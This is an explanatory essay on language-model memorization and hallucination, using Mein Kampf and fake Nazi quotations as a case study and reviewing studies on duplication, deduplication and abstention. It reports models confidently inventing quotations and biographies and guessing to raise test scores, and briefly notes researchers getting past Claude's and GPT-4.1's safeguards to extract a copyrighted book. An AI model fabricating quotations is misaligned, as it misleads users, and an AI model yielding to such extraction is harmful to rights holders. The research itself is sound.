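In *Hubble*, the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, which the researchers call dilution. A passage copied 16 times in 100 billion tokens appears about once every 6 billion tokens. To appear at the same rate in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it would need 2,400 copies. That is probably far too high for today's large models, because bigger models need fewer copies, but *Hubble*'s models are too small to show how much model size offsets dilution.

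The timing of the insertions also mattered. When the researchers inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Passages inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than passages spread evenly throughout training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that a lot of memorization in Pythia happens early in training. The two results are compatible if the text that Pythia memorized early kept appearing later in training.

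The *Hubble* result most relevant to *Mein Kampf* is that a book's popularity had little effect on how easily models memorized its passages. The researchers had expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize than equally duplicated passages from obscure ones, since the web contains more discussion of popular books. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter models and only a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models. If this holds for larger models, a century of commentary on *Mein Kampf* does little to help a model recite it, except where the commentary quotes it.

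### Why exact wording is fragile

A model writes a quotation one token at a time, and a single wrong token spoils it. Suppose the model has a 99% chance of getting each token right. The chance that a 50-token quotation comes out perfect is then

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. At 95% per token it is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. At 90%, it is about 0.5%. Length makes things worse, so that even at 99% per token, a paragraph of 200 tokens comes out perfect only about 13% of the time.

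A model that gets each token right 95% of the time makes two or three errors in 50 tokens on average. All of these quotations would still read fluently, because the wrong tokens are usually plausible words that fit the grammar.

The calculation assumes that the model has the same chance of getting each token right, whatever happened elsewhere in the passage, but studies of whole books suggest that recall is very uneven. If a model recites half of a book's passages perfectly and gets 90% of tokens right in the other half, its average accuracy is still 95%, but about half of its quotations are perfect, rather than the 8% the calculation gave. Average accuracy for a whole book is therefore a poor guide to how accurately the model will recite any particular passage.

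### Some books whole, most books hardly at all

The study that tested *Beloved* covered 200 books and 14 open models. Llama 3.1 70B had trained on all of the books but had memorized almost nothing from most of them. At the study's minimum threshold of 0.1%, the model could reproduce about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book and 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. For Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure was under 0.4% at every threshold reported, from 1% up.

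A 0.1% chance means one success in a thousand attempts on average. That is useful evidence of memorization, but someone who asks only once is unlikely to get the passage. Only 43% of *Harry Potter* was in passages that Llama had at least a 50% chance of reciting correctly. Still, when the researchers gave the model the first few words and let it continue, it produced a nearly exact copy of the entire book.

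Recall of the same book also varies between models. At a 1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 91% of *Harry Potter* and the largest Pythia model 0.4%, although both had trained on it. Llama was about six times as large, but the gap is so wide that differences in training must also matter.

Ahmed and colleagues tried something similar with four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered the following shares of the first *Harry Potter* book, counting only long, nearly exact stretches:

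| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model and had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter and may well have memorized more than it reproduced. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most experiments on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

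When the models failed to reproduce a book, they often wrote text that someone who remembered the plot but not the prose could easily mistake for it. GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* contained no stretch long enough to count as recall, but it had the right characters in the right forest, facing the right monsters. Ahmed and colleagues noticed the same pattern with every model, though they looked at such text only informally.

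These experiments set out to recover as much text as possible, but long recitation is rare in ordinary use. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a travel blog, and searched a large collection of web text for matches to the output. On average, 8% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online. Fifty characters is only about nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

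The chatbots also included some real, word-for-word quotations without being asked. But they sometimes attributed these quotations to the wrong person or to nobody. Even a model that has memorized a line from *Mein Kampf* might therefore give the teacher the wrong chapter.

### How many copies of *Mein Kampf*?

No one has published a count of how often each translation appears in a major corpus, so the numbers below are made up for illustration. Suppose a crawl contains 60 complete English copies of *Mein Kampf* across four translations. The developer then removes duplicates but misses some because of scanning errors or differences in layout.

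| Translation | Copies in the crawl | Copies after deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 |
| B | 15 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| All four | 60 | 11 |

If the four translators worded a sentence differently, sixty copies give the model only 30 exposures to the most common version before deduplication and 5 after it. Five is close to the level at which *Hubble*'s 8-billion-parameter model showed no exact recall, even though its corpus was far smaller than those developers now use.

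The four translations might still teach the model what Hitler argued. Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of the same biography instead of exact copies. When the number of repetitions was high, the larger of these models was better at supplying a detail when given only the person's name. Translations are a kind of paraphrase, so a model could plausibly learn the content of a chapter well without firmly memorizing any one wording of it. It might then join the first half of a sentence from one translation to the second half from another, producing a sentence that appears in neither.

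Recall could be higher for some texts. A German speaker can ask for a German text in the original, which avoids the split between translations, although German makes up a much smaller share of most corpora. The Christchurch manifesto was written in English, so its English copies aren't split between translations. Quotation adds more copies of famous lines.

Models are least likely to recite obscure material. An ordinary article in *Der Stürmer* from 1938 may exist online in a single transcription, or only as a scanned page that a crawler can't read as text. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model would learn to recite it from one copy. To blame a hate filter for a missing quotation, a researcher would need to show that an otherwise identical model trained without the filter gets the quotation right. The unfiltered model would probably also fail to recite most of *Der Stürmer*.

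## What can a model still quote once the original texts are gone?

Deleting every copy of *Mein Kampf* from a corpus leaves behind the sentences that historians, journalists and encyclopedia writers have quoted from it. A model trained on that corpus could probably recite a few famous lines and summarise most chapters, but it could reproduce almost nothing else word for word. It would also learn some fake quotations, because books and web pages repeat those too.

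### Deleting text and training again

The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, in which a model completed a list of American presidents that had been deleted from its training data. The researchers trained four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took a snippet from each document, consisting of its first 50 tokens, then prompted each model with the first 25 and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 snippets. The researchers then deleted these snippets from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch on the rest and repeated the test.

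When only exact copies of the snippets were deleted, the new model still completed 40% of them. Stricter rules deleted any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a shorter run of tokens with a snippet.

| What the researchers deleted | Share of the corpus left | Deleted snippets the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a snippet | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Stretches sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
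| Stretches sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Stretches sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% |

Many of the snippets survived the exact deletion because near-copies of them remained in the corpus. One snippet quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees a speedy and public trial. A remaining page quoted the amendment with an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public", and another differed slightly in punctuation and capitalization. The rule missed both pages, and the new model learned the amendment from pages like them.

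The stricter rules caught most near-copies but missed some shorter overlaps. Even after the 20-token deletion, the new model could complete the clause that makes the Constitution "the supreme Law of the Land", presumably because other pages quoted it in smaller pieces or with small changes.

Many of the other passages a model could still complete were predictable. A genealogy site, for example, used the same paragraph for every surname, so a model could complete one family's page after training on another's. After the 5-token deletion, almost all the passages it could still complete were lists or repeated patterns, and the famous quotations were no longer among them. A poster about the experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren’t Explicitly Trained On*, gives the example of Martin Luther King's "I still have a dream", which a model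 can continue after the exact deletion but not after the 5-token one.

The researchers randomly chose six passages that models could still quote after the originals were deleted, searched the corpus for near-copies, and found them for all six. They found no case in which a model had reconstructed a deleted prose passage from its general knowledge of the subject.

The 40% figure covers only snippets that a model had already memorized, taken from the openings of web pages, where standard text is common. It does not imply that a model could still quote 40% of a deleted book. A page of *Mein Kampf* that nobody quotes has no near-copies in the training data once all the editions are removed.

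For a famous line, however, deleting the book is a weaker measure than any rule in the table. Even the mildest rule removed exact copies of a snippet from every document, including those that only quoted it, whereas deleting *Mein Kampf* leaves all the word-for-word quotations in other people's books and articles.

The developer could delete those as well, but the 5-token rule removed almost a third of Liu and colleagues' corpus. Filtering for a single book would remove less, because a book is much shorter than their snippets, which totaled about 7.6 million tokens. But the rule would still remove passages from the history articles that a developer would want to keep.

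### Can a model join the pieces?

If one historian quotes the first half of a paragraph and another quotes the second half, a model could conceivably put the paragraph back together. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this. They took passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent for existing models to have trained on, made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, and briefly trained the models further on the copies.

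In one version of the test, each copy contained overlapping pieces of the passage surrounded by random tokens. The models mostly failed to recite the passage when the pieces were 25 tokens long, and only some succeeded when they were 100 tokens long. In another version, each copy kept the passage's full length, but random tokens replaced about half of the real ones, in different places each time. Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could recite the original after training on these copies.

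A real corpus is unlikely to contain 2,000 scrambled copies of a page of Hitler's book. But the contrast suggests that a few badly scanned copies of the whole book, which a filter might easily miss, could teach a model more of the wording than many clean excerpts.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much imperfect copies contribute to memorization. They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens, inserted ten copies of each into a public-domain book, and trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then tested how well the model's probabilities for the wording distinguished these passages from 100 similar ones it had never trained on. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

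The score was 0.59 with a single copy and 0.90 with ten identical copies. When the researchers changed four tokens in nine of the ten copies, it fell only to 0.87, and with 32 tokens changed it was still 0.68. The altered copies therefore reinforced one another, an effect the researchers call mosaic memory.

These scores measure traces of training and not recitation. In *Hubble*, too, a passage became more probable after fewer copies than exact recall required.

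A later version of the work, *The mosaic memory of large language models* by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), includes a recitation test that shows how large this difference can be. After a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on ten exact copies of a passage, the score for detecting the passage was 0.96. But when the model was given the first half, its continuation was on average only 21% similar to the real second half, measured by how many tokens would have to change. The similarity was 15% when ten tokens were altered in nine of the copies, and 12% with a single copy. Altered copies therefore helped a little, but even ten exact copies did not make a model of this size recite reliably.

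The later version also estimates what one altered copy is worth, compared with an exact copy:

| Kind of copy | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 5 of 100 tokens replaced | about 0.8 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random had 0.43 times the effect of an exact copy. This was a larger effect than any of the paraphrases had, even though they kept the meaning. The researchers caution that bigger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

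If the same holds for hate literature, other translations of *Mein Kampf* would help a model slightly in reciting a chapter, and summaries would hardly help at all. In the made-up corpus with five copies of translation A and six copies of other translations, those six would help about as much as one or two extra copies of A, assuming a translation is as useful as a paraphrase.

Shilov and colleagues found that a model memorizes a passage better from copies with tokens cut from the start or end than from copies with the same number removed throughout. An article that quotes one complete sentence of Hitler's therefore probably does more to help a model recall his wording than an article that quotes only phrases from that sentence.

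### What writers copy out

Most secondary texts quote very little of a book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that about 61% of the long passages models recited from copyrighted books, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, appeared in neither of two huge web corpora. The recited text therefore seems to come from the books themselves.

Scholarly editions are an exception because they can reproduce the original text. Zimmermann (2017), in *On the Advantage and Disadvantage of the 2016 Model of 'Mein Kampf'*, describes a German critical edition that prints Hitler's entire text with some 3,700 notes on its background, sources and falsehoods. If developers keep this edition, they keep all of *Mein Kampf*, but removing it also removes a detailed rebuttal of the book. An earlier Hebrew edition contained only the parts its editors considered historically important. A model trained on that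 edition might recite those parts but not the rest of the book.

The "big lie" passage in the tenth chapter of the first volume of *Mein Kampf* is a good example of what survives filtering. In it, Hitler accuses Jews of lying on a grand scale and claims that ordinary people believe big lies more readily than small ones. Many writers quote the claim as Hitler's own propaganda method, although he attributes the method to his enemies.

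Randall Bytwerk, who runs an online archive of Nazi propaganda, quotes Ralph Manheim's translation of the passage, in which people "more easily fall victim to a big lie than to a little one" (Bytwerk, *False Nazi Quotations*, 2026). The Jewish Virtual Library's *Joseph Goebbels* uses a different wording, in which people "more readily fall victims to the big lie than the small lie". This appears to come from James Murphy's 1939 translation, judging by an extract in *If you are going to tell a lie, tell a big one*, a web page on the history of the phrase.

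No one has tested a model trained on data that excludes every edition of the book but keeps everything other people have written about it. The last column below is therefore a guess based on the experiments above.

| Part of the passage | What other texts preserve | What a model could probably produce |
|---|---|---|
| People believe big lies more easily than small ones | Many exact quotations, in at least two translations | The sentence, perhaps with the translations mixed |
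| They tell small lies themselves but would be ashamed of big ones | Fewer quotations, some of them cut | The gist, with some of the right words |
| They go on doubting even when they see the facts | A few long quotations | The gist |
| The accusation against Jews in the Vienna press | Mostly paraphrases by historians | Who accused whom, but not the wording |
| The rest of the page | Very little | Nothing reliable |

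Even the famous sentence is not entirely safe. The two translations differ at four points: "easily" or "readily", "victim" or "victims", "a big lie" or "the big lie", and the ending. If a model chose between them at random each time, it could write

2⁴ = 16

different sentences, only two of which are genuine. A real model would do much better, because once it has written "readily", Murphy's next words become more probable. But a single slip could produce "more readily fall victim to a big lie than to a little one", which is neither Manheim's wording nor Murphy's.

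That mixture at least keeps Hitler's meaning. Elsewhere, the choice of a single word can change it. The German *Entwicklung*, for example, can mean "development" or "evolution". Manheim always chose "development". *Did Hitler Use the Term "Evolution" in Mein Kampf?* favors "evolution" in some passages, which a critic, Robert Richards, has called a "sly trick". A chatbot that attributed the word "evolution" to Manheim's translation would be inventing evidence for one side of that dispute.

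A single translation can also exist in several versions. Bytwerk, in *Errors in the Ford Translation of Mein Kampf*, recalls pointing out many mistakes in Michael Ford's English translation, most of which Ford then corrected. An article that quotes an early copy may contain wording that Ford later changed.

### Quotations that nobody can trace

The best-known fake Nazi quotation begins "If you tell a lie big enough and keep repeating it" and goes on to claim that the state must suppress the truth. Writers usually credit it to Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister. In April 2025, Bytwerk found it on 14,000 web pages and in hundreds of books, and he has never seen anyone cite a source. Several hundred pages give it in German, also without a source, and one notes that it was translated back from English.

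Bytwerk has not read everything Goebbels wrote, so he can't completely rule out that Goebbels originated the saying. But he thinks it very unlikely, because Goebbels always insisted in public that propaganda had to be truthful, and a propagandist who announced that he was going to lie would be ineffective.

Some genuine texts come close to the saying. In "Churchill's Lie Factory", an article from January 1941, Goebbels accused the English of telling big lies and sticking to them. The Jewish Virtual Library quotes a profile of Hitler by the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service. The profile lists among his rules that people will believe a big lie sooner than a little one, and will eventually believe it if they hear it often enough. That is very similar to the first sentence of the fake, but American analysts wrote it to describe Hitler. Nobody has shown that the fake came from either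 text, and the idea is older than both. In December 1888, a St. Louis newspaper carried an overcoat advertisement headed "If You Tell a Lie Tell a Big One".

Another false Goebbels quotation, which includes the claim that truth was "entirely subordinate to tactics and psychology", comes from the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper. He was summarising Goebbels's thinking in his introduction to a 1978 edition of the diaries, and later writers put the summary in quotation marks and attributed it to Goebbels. An AI tool made the same mistake with Pierre Poilievre's views, and a model trained on secondary texts could also copy such errors from human writers.

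Some real quotations are attributed to the wrong person. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, supposedly said that he reached for his revolver whenever he heard the word "culture". Bytwerk traces the line to *Schlageter*, a play by the Nazi writer Hanns Johst, citing Paul Boller and John George's *They Never Said It* (1989).

A model may well recite the fake Goebbels saying more accurately than the real passage from *Mein Kampf*, because the fake circulates in English in one standard wording, while the real passage has several translations. Removing duplicate documents leaves many copies of the saying in place, because it appears on thousands of pages that otherwise differ. Shilov and colleagues found more than 700,000 sequences that each occurred at least a thousand times in SlimPajama, a large corpus whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents.

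Corrections also add copies of the fake saying to the training data. Bytwerk and the Jewish Virtual Library both print it in full to debunk it, so training on their pages reinforces the wording along with the warning. An older version of the Jewish Virtual Library's page presented the saying as genuine and cited only a quotation website. A corpus that includes old web crawls could easily contain both the mistake and the correction.

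Keeping the primary texts would probably help with some of these errors. A model trained on *Mein Kampf* can learn the whole "big lie" passage, including the accusation that many pages leave out when they quote the famous sentence. Without the book, the model can learn that context only from historians who explain it.

The primary texts are less useful against invented quotations. Bytwerk reports that "What luck for rulers that men do not think", popularly attributed to Hitler, is in neither *Mein Kampf* nor the Domarus edition of Hitler's speeches. A model can't search its training data for a quotation, and training on everything Goebbels published would not directly teach it that a particular sentence is missing. Pages like Bytwerk's are likely to help more, if the filters keep them.

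No one seems to have tested whether removing primary texts makes a model more likely to accept a popular misquotation. In the nearest experiment, reported in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024) gave three open models 400-word extracts from ten popular books and asked who had written them. One model, Mixtral 8x7B, often named the wrong author for three of the books. For the worst of these, it scored 0.87 on the researchers' scale of false answers, where 1 is the worst possible. But the extracts were genuine, and the researchers did not change the models' training data. Settling the question would require asking models trained with and without the Nazi texts where a mixture of real and fake quotations came from.

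## Does partial knowledge lead a model to invent quotations?

Partial knowledge probably does lead a model to invent quotations, though the evidence comes from questions about facts, not requests for quotations. If a model has learned a lot about *Mein Kampf* but not its wording, its training still pushes it to produce a passage. The internal signals that would make it decline also seem to respond more to the book's familiar title than to the missing wording.

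Researchers call fluent but false output a "hallucination". The term covers invented dates and court cases as well as confabulated quotations.

### What pretraining teaches

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Suppose a prompt ends with "In the eleventh chapter, Hitler writes:" and an opening quotation mark. In the training data, such a mark is nearly always followed by a quotation and rarely by an admission that the writer has forgotten the words. The model therefore gives high probability to words that sound like Hitler. If it never learned the real sentence, it spreads that probability over a huge number of sentences that would fit and generates one of them, which looks the same as a recalled sentence.

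Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that this follows from predicting text well and would happen even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible but false. The model's own probabilities can sort the pile, if every statement above a certain probability counts as true. The researchers proved that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes:

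false output ≳ 2 × sorting mistakes

If 10% of the statements are sorted incorrectly, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be false. This bound applies when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as the researchers expect them to be after pretraining. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers for every right one, and a 50-token passage has far more possible wrong versions.

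A model could probably tell the real "big lie" sentence from an imitation, because so many writers quote it. For a page of *Mein Kampf* that nobody quotes, a model that never trained on the book might do little better than chance. If it sorts wrongly nearly 50% of the time, the bound approaches 100%, so nearly every quotation it gave from that page would be false. The theorem is about a model's output in general, so applying it to one kind of request is a stretch, but the direction seems right.

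For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory also gives a minimum error rate based on repetition. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. After every edition of a book is deleted, many of its passages appear only once, quoted by a single historian, or not at all. The theory doesn't give an error rate for quotations, which are much longer than dates.

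A model that always answered "I don't know" would never invent a quotation. Pretraining doesn't produce such a model, because it would be useless at predicting text, but later training can teach a model to abstain sometimes.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues think later training falls short partly because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

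Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets four of them right. B scores 64 points to A's 60, despite giving 36 false answers. A developer who tunes models to do well on this test will end up with a model like B.

Taking points away for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *c* points, then answering earns on average

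*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points. Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a one-point penalty, B's score drops from 64 to 28, and A still has 60.

The teacher from the earlier example would want a heavy penalty for false quotations. If a false quotation on her handout is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the chatbot should quote only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A model with 95% accuracy on each token has an 8% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage perfectly, so it should abstain, although under the usual scoring it should guess.

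Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Llama model for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that suited his field, but the titles and the years they gave were all wrong. An invented passage from *Mein Kampf* would probably be similar, with the right themes and a specific but false chapter number.

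The argument shows that guessing raises test scores, but not how much those scores influence a chatbot's behaviour. Developers also train models on examples of declining to answer, which discourages guessing. When a chatbot does decline, the model must have some internal mechanism for separating questions it can answer from those it can't, and researchers have partly identified that mechanism.

### A signal for familiar names

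Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's internal activity at the last token of each name. A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks this activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. One feature responded almost only to known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another responded almost only to unknown names, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

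To find out whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers changed them artificially while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names:

- Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time.
- Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often than before.
- Altering the model so that it could no longer produce the unknown-name signal made it decline far less often.

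The model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but strengthening its known-name feature made it invent an answer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also seems to interfere with recall. In a model that has learned facts linked to a name, certain components retrieve those facts and move them to the place where the answer begins. The unknown-name feature reduced those components' attention to the name.

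*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model declines by default because one group of features favours saying that it can't help, and features for familiar names suppress this default. A blog summary, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, gives Michael Jordan as an example of such a name. It also says the process can go wrong when a name, such as that of the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model doesn't know the requested information.

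The two studies describe the mechanism differently. In Gemma, an unfamiliar name makes the model decline to answer, whereas in Haiku, a familiar name stops it from declining. In both cases, whether the model declines depends heavily on the name, which it usually processes before it starts looking for the answer.

### A famous title and a missing text

*Mein Kampf* is about as familiar as a title can be. Suppose a developer removes every edition from the corpus and keeps the commentary. When the teacher asks the resulting model for a passage, something like this may happen:

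1. The title appears in a great many articles, so the model registers it as familiar.
2. Familiarity suppresses the tendency to decline.
3. The model recalls what commentary has taught it, such as Hitler's themes, his targets and the order of the chapters.
4. It has no wording to recall, so it writes a sentence that fits those themes.

In this account, filtering makes a chatbot least reliable on famous works, because the chatbot still recognizes the title but can't recall the text. An obscure pamphlet might be safer, since the chatbot wouldn't recognize its title and would still tend to decline. Removing the commentary as well might reduce the number of invented passages, but it would leave the model with very little knowledge of Nazism.

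No one has tested this on a book, and there are reasons to doubt it. Both studies looked at small models and simple facts about people or things. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers, so familiarity with a name is not the only signal available. A chatbot could also have learned to be careful with any request for exact words, even from a famous book.

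Research papers offer a rough comparison, because a model can know that a paper exists without knowing what is in it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gave models research questions based on papers published up to 2023. Half the papers had more than 1,000 citations, and half had 5 to 30. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge checked whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim.

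| Model | Claims with a wrong or missing source | Claims the source did not support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Without search, Opus named a real source for about 61% of its claims, but only about 16% of all its claims had support. So when it named a real source, the source supported the claim at most about a quarter of the time. For GPT-5.2 the figure was at most 36%. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because titles appear across the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in the paper itself. Filtering out *Mein Kampf* but keeping articles about it would be a deliberate way of creating the same imbalance.

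The percentages measure unsupported claims, not misquotations. The judge counted a claim as unsupported even if the source supported part of it, and it agreed with human checkers about 88% of the time. The models also date from late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. The results are still relevant here because they show that a model can know a text's title without knowing its contents.

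The study also found that models made more false claims in later rounds of its three-round conversations on legal, medical and research questions. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's wrong references from the first round of research questions reappeared later, compared with about 4% for Opus. If the teacher receives an invented sentence and asks for the next one, the model continues from text that includes the invented sentence.

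### Do models abstain more when they know less?

A second experiment in *HALLUHARD* compared questions about things that models barely know with questions about things that don't exist. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, using the same templates for real and made-up items when the questions were about artworks or research papers. One question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represented a work by an artist the researchers had invented.

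Models abstained more often on the invented items than on the real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that this is because an obscure real title leaves a faint trace in the training data, while an invented one leaves no consistent trace. A faint trace gives the model some chance of being right, which is enough to make guessing worthwhile under the usual scoring.

A much larger study, Li and Shi's *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), seems at first to contradict this. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people, projects and other named things, telling the models to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognise the name. An automated judge counted a name as recognised only if the answer contained a specific, correct fact that the model couldn't have guessed from the prompt. When results were compared by group (mathematics olympiad medallists, for example), models replied "unknown"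 more often for groups in which they recognised fewer names.

But they also gave more bad answers. The clearest figures come from 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. Li and Shi ranked the events by views of each one's Wikipedia article in its first year, then divided them into ten groups. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting the recognised events and the "unknown" replies.

| Group of events | Typical first-year page views | Recognised | "Unknown" | Neither |
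|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 2,415 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| Fourth | 39,348 | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Seventh | 251,374 | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| Most viewed | 3,312,033 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

The "neither" category includes vague answers and answers that only restated the prompt, as well as inventions. Even so, for the least viewed events, these answers were more than twice as common as "unknown". Abstention rose as knowledge fell, but not by as much.

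The same figures provide a rough test of whether models abstain less on famous events. When a model failed to show that it recognised an event, it replied "unknown" about 32% of the time for the three least viewed groups and about 15% of the time for the three most viewed. The published percentages for the famous events are so small that rounding could shift the 15% by several points in either direction. Still, models that failed on a famous event seem to have been less likely to reply "unknown", as the account of familiar names would predict.

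However, another part of the study suggests that a name's fame alone does not lead a model to judge that it knows more about it. Li and Shi gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which one they knew more about, with "equal" and "neither" also allowed as answers. In a few pairs, the model had earlier failed to recognise the more widely known name. The models chose that name at most 9% of the time and declined to choose between 35% and 64% of the time. There were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model.

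Asking a chatbot whether it knows a text is different from asking it to produce the text. If the teacher asked directly, the chatbot might well admit that it can't recite *Mein Kampf*, but it might still produce a passage when she asks for one.

The two studies are consistent if invention is most common when a model has partial knowledge of a name. The best models tend to identify a name as unfamiliar if they have learned nothing about it, and they answer correctly about names they have learned well. For names in between, some models abstain and others guess. In the test with pairs of names, the models answered "neither" at least 95% of the time when both names were fictional, which agrees with what Fan and colleagues found for invented artworks and papers.

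The choice of model matters too. Li and Shi describe one cluster of models that often replied "unknown" and another that always produced a confident biography instead. Across the study, about a third of the roughly 128,000 answers other than "unknown" contained no specific fact that the judge could verify. Some of the worst were entirely fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names. A program that compared texts by topic could not reliably tell these from the real biographies. Comparing topics would be just as unreliable for checking a quotation from Hitler.

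Small models can invent answers even about names they know nothing about. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about made-up people, places and companies. The right response was always to decline, but the models often answered. One placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The models had to reply with a single short phrase, which probably made them less likely to explain that they didn't know.

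How often models invented an answer depended on the kind of fact requested. Some kinds have a regular structure inside a model, so that roughly the same mathematical step leads from any landmark to a country. Others, such as a company's chief executive, are less regular. Models tended to invent more answers for the more regular kinds, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 across models. Lu and colleagues suggest that a regular structure makes it easy for a model to produce a plausible answer without knowing the real one.

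It is hard to tell what this implies for quotations. Models might decline more often, because they can't easily work out a particular sentence in a book from its title. But if models answer whenever they can easily produce something plausible, they would be prone to invent quotations from Hitler, because they have learned what he sounded like from a century of commentary.

### Wrong answers despite the right knowledge

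A model can also make mistakes about things it has learned. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (*HACK*, 2025) distinguished these errors from those due to ignorance in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each general-knowledge question six times. If a model was right all six times, they treated the answer as known, and if it was wrong all six, as unknown. They then repeated the questions with known answers under different instructions.

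The models got between 3% and 14% of the questions whose answers they knew wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Adding "give me only the exact words" to a request for a quotation may therefore do less to prevent invented quotations than the teacher hopes.

To check that the two kinds of error differ, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity in the direction associated with correct answers. This can only help if the model contains the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and about 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones.

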